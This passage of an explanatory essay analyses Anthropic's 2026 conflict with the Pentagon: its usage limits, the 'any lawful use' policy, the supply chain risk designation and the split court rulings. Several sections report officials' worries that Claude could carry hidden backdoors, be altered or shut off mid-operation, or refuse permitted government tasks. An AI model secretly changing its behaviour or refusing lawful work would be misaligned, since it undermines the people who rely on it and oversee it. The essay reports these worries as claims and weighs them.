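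Critics also objected to Palantir itself. One commenter had little trouble with Anthropic working for the US military but worried about its ties to Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir. Others, according to The Decoder, objected that Palantir helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement track migrants. The site did not report that Claude had any part in that work, and Anthropic had turned down surveillance requests from federal law enforcement contractors in 2025. The more serious problem is that Anthropic relied on a partner that needed the Pentagon more than it needed Anthropic. When the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke out, *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* (Gioino, 2026) described it as a danger to Palantir's business. A company in that position has little reason to report its best customer for breaking a supplier's rules. Anthropic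 replied that its terms also bound Palantir, which is true but does not give Palantir any more reason to report violations.

The limits also don't protect foreigners from surveillance. Fowler asked Hubinger whether he would change his mind about the partnership if the US used Claude to pick out tens of thousands of union activists and their families from social media and phone data, then gave the list to a pro-American despot who tortured them to death. Neither of Anthropic's two limits would clearly forbid the US role, because the victims are not Americans and people do the killing. In his January essay, Amodei suggested that some large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should count as a crime against humanity, wherever it happens. Anthropic does not appear to have explained why its contract should protect only Americans from such surveillance.

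The limits also don't rule out much killing. Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic accepted "98% or 99%" of the uses the Pentagon wanted, and he endorsed partly autonomous weapons in his statement. Banning the last one or two percent doesn't address the concerns of someone who objects to building tools of war. One LessWrong user warned Anthropic's staff that they might end up with the blood of millions on their hands, and that their example would weaken San Francisco's reluctance to build such things until the city was selling surveillance tools to dictators. Amodei disagrees with such critics. He thinks American military strength protects democracy, and he has never claimed that Claude would be kept out of war. He has said less about the example Anthropic sets for other companies.

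Many people in the safety community supported Anthropic after its break with the Pentagon. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host at the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, defended the company's refusal against charges of hypocrisy, naivety and contempt for democracy. A reader replied that nobody they knew in the community had sided with the government, but that many had become "increasingly uncritical supporters of Anthropic" because the government was so obviously in the wrong.

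## The Pentagon's case for any lawful use, and how the partnership ended

The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit on its use of AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this policy in a memorandum on January 9, 2026, writing "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. Under that provision, a supplier could not prohibit any use that was legal.

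### Who should set the limits

Hegseth's main argument was about authority. Congress makes the laws on war and surveillance, the president commands the armed forces, and voters can replace both. In his February 27 post announcing the break, Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the military's future, "not unelected tech executives."

On this view, it hardly matters whether a supplier's limits are sensible. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If so, Anthropic's two limits would have ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do, and its objection was to letting a company write them.

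The two sides agreed less than Parnell's statement suggests, because Anthropic's limit also covered mass surveillance using data the government can legally buy. The argument from authority is also weaker where the executive branch writes its own rules, as it does for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful. Still, Anthropic had no democratic mandate to set these limits either.

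The Pentagon also argued that a supplier's limits are dangerous during operations. Emil Michael, the technology chief who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote on March 2 that the company's terms went beyond the law and amounted to "an operational veto." The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, took the same position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objected to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical AI system "reserves control over lawful military uses." Thayer also filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, from groups that included retired military officers and employees of OpenAI and Google.

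Michael's last argument was that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party," possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. Nobody can fully inspect a large language model, and testing covers only a sample of the situations in which it will be used. This worry is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models, so its case for singling out Anthropic depended on distrust of the company.

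### From GenAI.mil to the February orders

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases." Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

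Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable." But he said the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. It was hard to reconcile the threat to label Anthropic a risk with the threat to compel it to supply Claude.

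Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Read literally, this meant that those companies could not use Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

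The government later conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, and its lawyers interpreted the designation itself much more narrowly. They told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Contractors could even use it as a tool to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

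Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They never reached a deal, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

Under the orders, Anthropic stood to lose far more than the Pentagon's business by refusing its terms. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about doing business with it. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars," many times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement.

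OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater." He was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business. The court's order quotes no contract with OpenAI, Google or xAI. But Hegseth's January memorandum required every AI contract to permit any lawful use, so new agreements with all three should include that term, whatever technical safeguards the companies added. Hegseth's remark that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that they resisted less, though he made it while negotiating.

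### The evidence for a veto

Michael wrote in his March 2 memo that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain." He later explained that he was referring to a meeting on December 4, 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said there that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

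If Michael's account is accurate, the phone call was a concession, because without it the contract would have forbidden the use. It was also a poor arrangement for a military emergency, because an officer with minutes to act would have had to reach an executive in San Francisco and persuade them to allow something the law already permitted. But if the officer did not call, Anthropic could not have stopped the use.

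Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned" the use of Claude during active military operations. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law, morality or something else. Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the operation or Claude's part in it. Amodei told the Pentagon before the February 27 orders that Anthropic had no objection to the use, which the government does not dispute.

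The D.C. Circuit appeals court gave much more weight to what is apparently the same episode. Its opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes a dispute over whether Anthropic's prohibitions covered an ongoing overseas operation, which left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended." But Michael thought the existing contract allowed the use. A supplier's question could still unsettle a customer in the middle of a war, especially if it came through another contractor. On the public evidence, though, Anthropic only asked a question and did not block any use of Claude.

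In a March 17 declaration, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he discussed only the danger that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. The Pentagon's own testing gave it some protection against that. Anthropic did want a contractual veto over two kinds of use, but there is little evidence that it wanted one over particular operations.

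### Why the two courts differed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes that Congress had assigned to different courts. Anthropic challenged the designation under Section 3252, a 2010 defense procurement law, before Judge Lin. The other designation relied on Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit. Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026, but the D.C. Circuit ruled against it 2–1 on September 25.

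The statutes are similar, but their wording differs in ways that mattered. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as a law against covert acts and hacking. She reasoned that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms, even if its stubbornness makes the Pentagon doubt it.

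Section 4713 refers to "any person," rather than an adversary, who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, concluded that manipulation does not require a bad motive. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

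On that reading, training Claude to refuse certain tasks can create a supply chain risk, even if the developer does it openly and for safety. Katsas noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing work for government users. He took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). At the hearing in May, Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

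This argument counts more against relying on language models in combat than against Anthropic's two limits. The limits were contract terms, and accepting the Pentagon's clause would not have changed Claude's training or made it more predictable. The government told Lin that it feared secret changes to the model whatever its contractual rights were. She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reasoning could apply to them too if the Pentagon came to distrust them.

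Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who subvert systems through deception. She warned that the majority's definition makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. Henderson did not reach the free speech question because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

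Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but they drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Lin noted that the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years without recording any supply chain concern. It raised one only after the dispute became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. Katsas replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and had still won a Pentagon agreement in 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay, and acted only when he finally refused the Pentagon's term.

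The timing can't settle this, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a public criticism and a final refusal. Michael's memo is better evidence. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, which supports Katsas, and also when it became "increasingly hostile" through the press, which supports Lin. The scale of the response also supports Lin, because a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can stop buying and has no obvious need to forbid unrelated companies from dealing with that supplier.

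Lin was reviewing that wider response, including Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, and it deferred more to the government on national security. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

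Neither court gave Anthropic a right to keep its contract. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and her earlier injunction had expressly allowed it to replace Claude. She objected that the Pentagon had gone further without explaining why milder measures would not work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of other companies' defense work. That could make refusing the Pentagon's terms much riskier for a company that sells mostly through contractors, as Anthropic did.

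### Removal from the Pentagon, and interest elsewhere

On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until about September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. The Pentagon ran slightly late and had apparently finished by October.

Meanwhile, other parts of the government were becoming interested in Mythos, a new Anthropic model. On April 7, after briefing senior officials at several agencies, Anthropic announced that it would deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later, Amodei and White House officials discussed possible collaboration. News reports from around that time, cited by the district court, indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and its reported deployment came weeks after Michael had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat."

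Lin counted this as evidence that the government did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur. An innocent explanation is possible, since an agency might trust a model to find software flaws but not to help plan strikes. But the government submitted no evidence for that or any other explanation.

Hegseth notified congressional committees of the Section 3252 designation in six identical letters, which left out the legally required discussion of milder measures. Congress had not asked the Pentagon for more information about the designation by the time of Lin's ruling.

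On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).
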